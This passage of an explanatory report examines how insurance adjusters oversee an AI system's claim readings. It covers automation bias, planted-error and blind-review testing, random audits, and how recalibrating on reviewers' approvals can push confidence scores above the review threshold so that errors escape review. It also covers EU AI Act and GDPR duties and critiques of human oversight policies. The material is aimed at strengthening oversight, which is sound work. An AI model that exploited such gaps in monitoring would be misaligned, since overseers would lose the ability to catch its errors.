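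Sixty tests reveal very little about any one adjuster. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score affects someone's job. By the formula they used, reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400 tests per person.

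Pistillo and colleagues caution that planted errors probably make reviewers look better than they are, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. The office can tell adjusters that it plants errors, as the airport did, but the planted files must look like any others. Someone also has to withdraw them before a payment or letter goes out. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues for such hidden tests in forensic laboratories but acknowledges that they are hard to set up.

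### Planting errors when the rule is ambiguous

The office could not use "not covered" as a planted error on Steve's claim, because three of the ten adjusters would honestly give that answer and the test would count their judgment as carelessness. It should plant only readings that every examiner on a panel, deciding alone, rejects.

Even a unanimous vote can mislead. If 30% of competent adjusters would accept a reading, five examiners chosen at random still have a 17% chance of all rejecting it (0.7⁵). The office should also ask the examiners for their reasons and use their reading only if they all cite the same words or the same fact. The claim for the device that broke on a kitchen table passes this test because every examiner would cite "while in or on the car".

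The system's own past mistakes make the best test cases, because invented errors may be too obvious. The panel found 90 wrong readings in the lowest-scoring group of its 1,000 claims, and the office could disguise and reuse any that all the examiners rejected. Buser and colleagues found that 100 tests per person were enough only if screeners detected fewer than 90% of the test images on average. The office should also plant some readings that the whole panel accepts, or an adjuster who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

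This restriction excludes wrong readings that one or two examiners would have accepted. The real queue contains such readings, and adjusters probably let more of them stand. The office's 55% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for the queue as a whole.

### Deciding the same claims blind

A blind second review, which can include the disputed claims, has another adjuster decide an escalated claim without seeing the system's reading or the first adjuster's answer. The results are informative only across many claims. Suppose the office reviews 100 escalated claims chosen at random. The first adjusters, who saw the system's reading, agreed with it on 78, while equally experienced adjusters who decided blind agreed with it on 57. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so seeing the reading probably changed many decisions.

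The comparison works even if nobody knows which answers are right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains why this matters in law: a single decision will rarely show automation bias, and the only way to judge the outcome of one legal procedure is through another. If the office also wants to know who was right, it can send the claims the two adjusters disagree on to the panel.

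### Auditing the claims that nobody reviewed

Neither test covers the 700 claims a month that the system decides by itself. Examiners should decide a random sample of these claims, again without seeing the system's answer. If they audit 50 a month and the error rate is still the 10% that the office once counted, they should find about five errors. At that rate, they would find ten or more in only about 2% of months, so finding that many is a good reason to stop and investigate. The sample has to be random because an examiner who picked suspicious-looking claims would miss mistakes in claims that look routine.

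The office can't rely on complaints instead. People who receive money they were not owed seldom complain, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* observes that others may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences of doing so.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes records for AI companies that would also suit a claims office. For a random sample of AI-generated work, a company would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, how serious any defect was, and whether the defect was found during the review or afterwards. The review is failing if most errors are found only after an adjuster has approved the reading, but if most are in claims that no adjuster saw, the office should look at the threshold.

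### How reviewers' mistakes can inflate the scores

The same mistakes can also corrupt the confidence scores. Panel decisions are expensive, so the office might be tempted to recalibrate the system on its adjusters' decisions, which it already has. In the lowest-scoring group, 55% of readings are correct. If adjusters accept all of those and 55% of the wrong ones, the share that appears correct is

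0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.7975

The next recalibration would raise the group's score from 0.55 to about 0.80, the office's threshold, although neither the system nor the clause has changed. If the adjusters then became slightly more lenient, the score would pass the threshold and the office would stop reviewing the group. It would expect about 40 errors among those 200 claims and get 90. Adjusters would no longer see these claims, so they would make no new decisions that might reveal the problem.

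In principle the office could undo the distortion. If A is the share of readings that adjusters approve and a is their false acceptance rate, the true share of correct readings is

p = (A − a) / (1 − a)

This gives 0.55 when a is exactly 0.55. But the planted errors showed only that a is probably between 0.42 and 0.68. Over that range, p falls from about 0.65 to 0.37, which is too wide a spread to be useful.

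The office can fix this by calibrating only on labels from people who had not seen the system's answer. Blind second reviews and audits both produce such labels. The office should record with every decision whether the person had seen the system's reading, and exclude the decisions where they had. Calibrating only on readings that adjusters overturned would make the system look far worse than it is, even if overturning a reading shows that the adjuster checked it.

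### Which remedies are worth their cost

The best place to start is having adjusters record an answer before they see the system's reading. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists this as a condition for effective review. The evidence is indirect, but in the wildlife photograph experiment, wrong predictions lowered people's accuracy more than right ones raised it. Each first answer is also a blind label, so the extra cost of about $6 per review also pays for calibration data. Scoring the first answers on planted claims would show whether adjusters are only guessing.

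An office that plants errors can easily give reviewers feedback, because it already knows the right answers. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. Participants did not check more often in the second round, but more of them recognised the defect.

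Such gains may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but it suggests that planting an error every week or two would help more than an annual training day. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong, which is closer to planting errors.

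Requiring adjusters to write down their reasons has weaker support. In the programming experiment, 26 of the 28 repaired defects were fixed after a check aimed at a particular requirement of the task, while general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example, rarely helped. Adjusters should therefore state on the office's form which words of the clause and which fact in the file decide the claim. This takes a few minutes and gives an auditor something to examine, but adjusters can learn to paste in the same sentence each time. None of this evidence shows that written reasons make people catch more wrong readings.

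The evidence for limits on load and for rotation comes mostly from airports. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which screeners detected fewer prohibited items after ten minutes when the workload was high. EU rules let screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says little is known about how their performance changes over time. Reading claim files differs from screening bags, so the office should look for its own limit by comparing results on planted errors early and late in the day. A limit on load may mean hiring more adjusters. Rotating them between escalated and ordinary claims costs much less and gives them more varied work.

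Changing the adjusters' targets may be the least expensive measure. An adjuster whose manager counts files closed per day has a reason to approve the system's readings, because overturning one takes longer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that overriding the system should not hurt a reviewer's career.

Written guidance removes work from the review queue. A ruling on portable devices would save more work than it takes to produce, and it would settle the claims on which an undecided adjuster is most likely to follow the system. The examiners should reach that ruling without seeing how the system usually reads the clause, or they may adopt that reading as policy.

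### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

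Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how the AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. The Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. The provider designs the screen, but the deployer sets the workload and trains the staff, so they argue that deployers plausibly share the duty for the causes they control. They also think a warning notice should not satisfy Article 14, because the article requires effective oversight. Proving a breach would be hard, and they expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might look for signs of inattention in the time stamps on decisions. Records of how many planted errors reviewers caught would be much stronger evidence.

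These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the new dates, given in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards meant to spell out the high-risk requirements had appeared, the one on quality management. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. Its insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a car insurer's claims desk probably falls outside it.

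The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Its Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a disability benefit clearly has such effects, but refusing to pay for a navigation device may not.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human signs it. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A legal commentary on Mondaq concludes that a person's involvement must rest on real deliberation and not be "merely apparent". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22. The European Commission's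 amendments to the GDPR were still only a proposal when Turki (2026) described them on 17 November in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

Green reports that guidance from European and British data protection authorities treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The concern is reasonable, but the agreement rate is a poor measure for the same reason that the override rate is. An office with an accurate system might tell its adjusters to overturn more readings to look attentive. It would do better to show the regulator how many planted errors its adjusters catch.

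### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Because oversight still looks like a safeguard, it makes agencies and the public more willing to accept a flawed system.

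Human review also shifts blame to the reviewers. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An insurer could truthfully say that an adjuster reviewed every low-scoring claim, even if adjusters let 55% of the wrong readings stand. The adjuster who signed the file would take the blame, although managers chose the system, the threshold and the workload.

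Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it should use one at all, and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

Laux and Ruschemeier agree with much of this diagnosis but would strengthen the duty of oversight instead of abandoning it. They want technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias. They also suggest that legislators may have chosen to tolerate some human error so that machines don't make the decisions. If so, evidence about accuracy alone cannot show that the policy is wrong.

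The evidence is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that staff using a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors, and that it is unclear how much oversight could improve with better design. Several of his examples concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a reviewer cannot disprove from documents on file. An adjuster can often check the AI's reading of a clause against its wording and the claim file, though not on a claim like Steve's.

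Green seems right to demand evidence, whatever one thinks of the rest of the argument. A benefits agency could run the planted-error test before launching a system and publish the result. But a trial can make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are, as the one in Colorado may have done, so permission to use the system should lapse unless the agency repeats the test under an ordinary workload.
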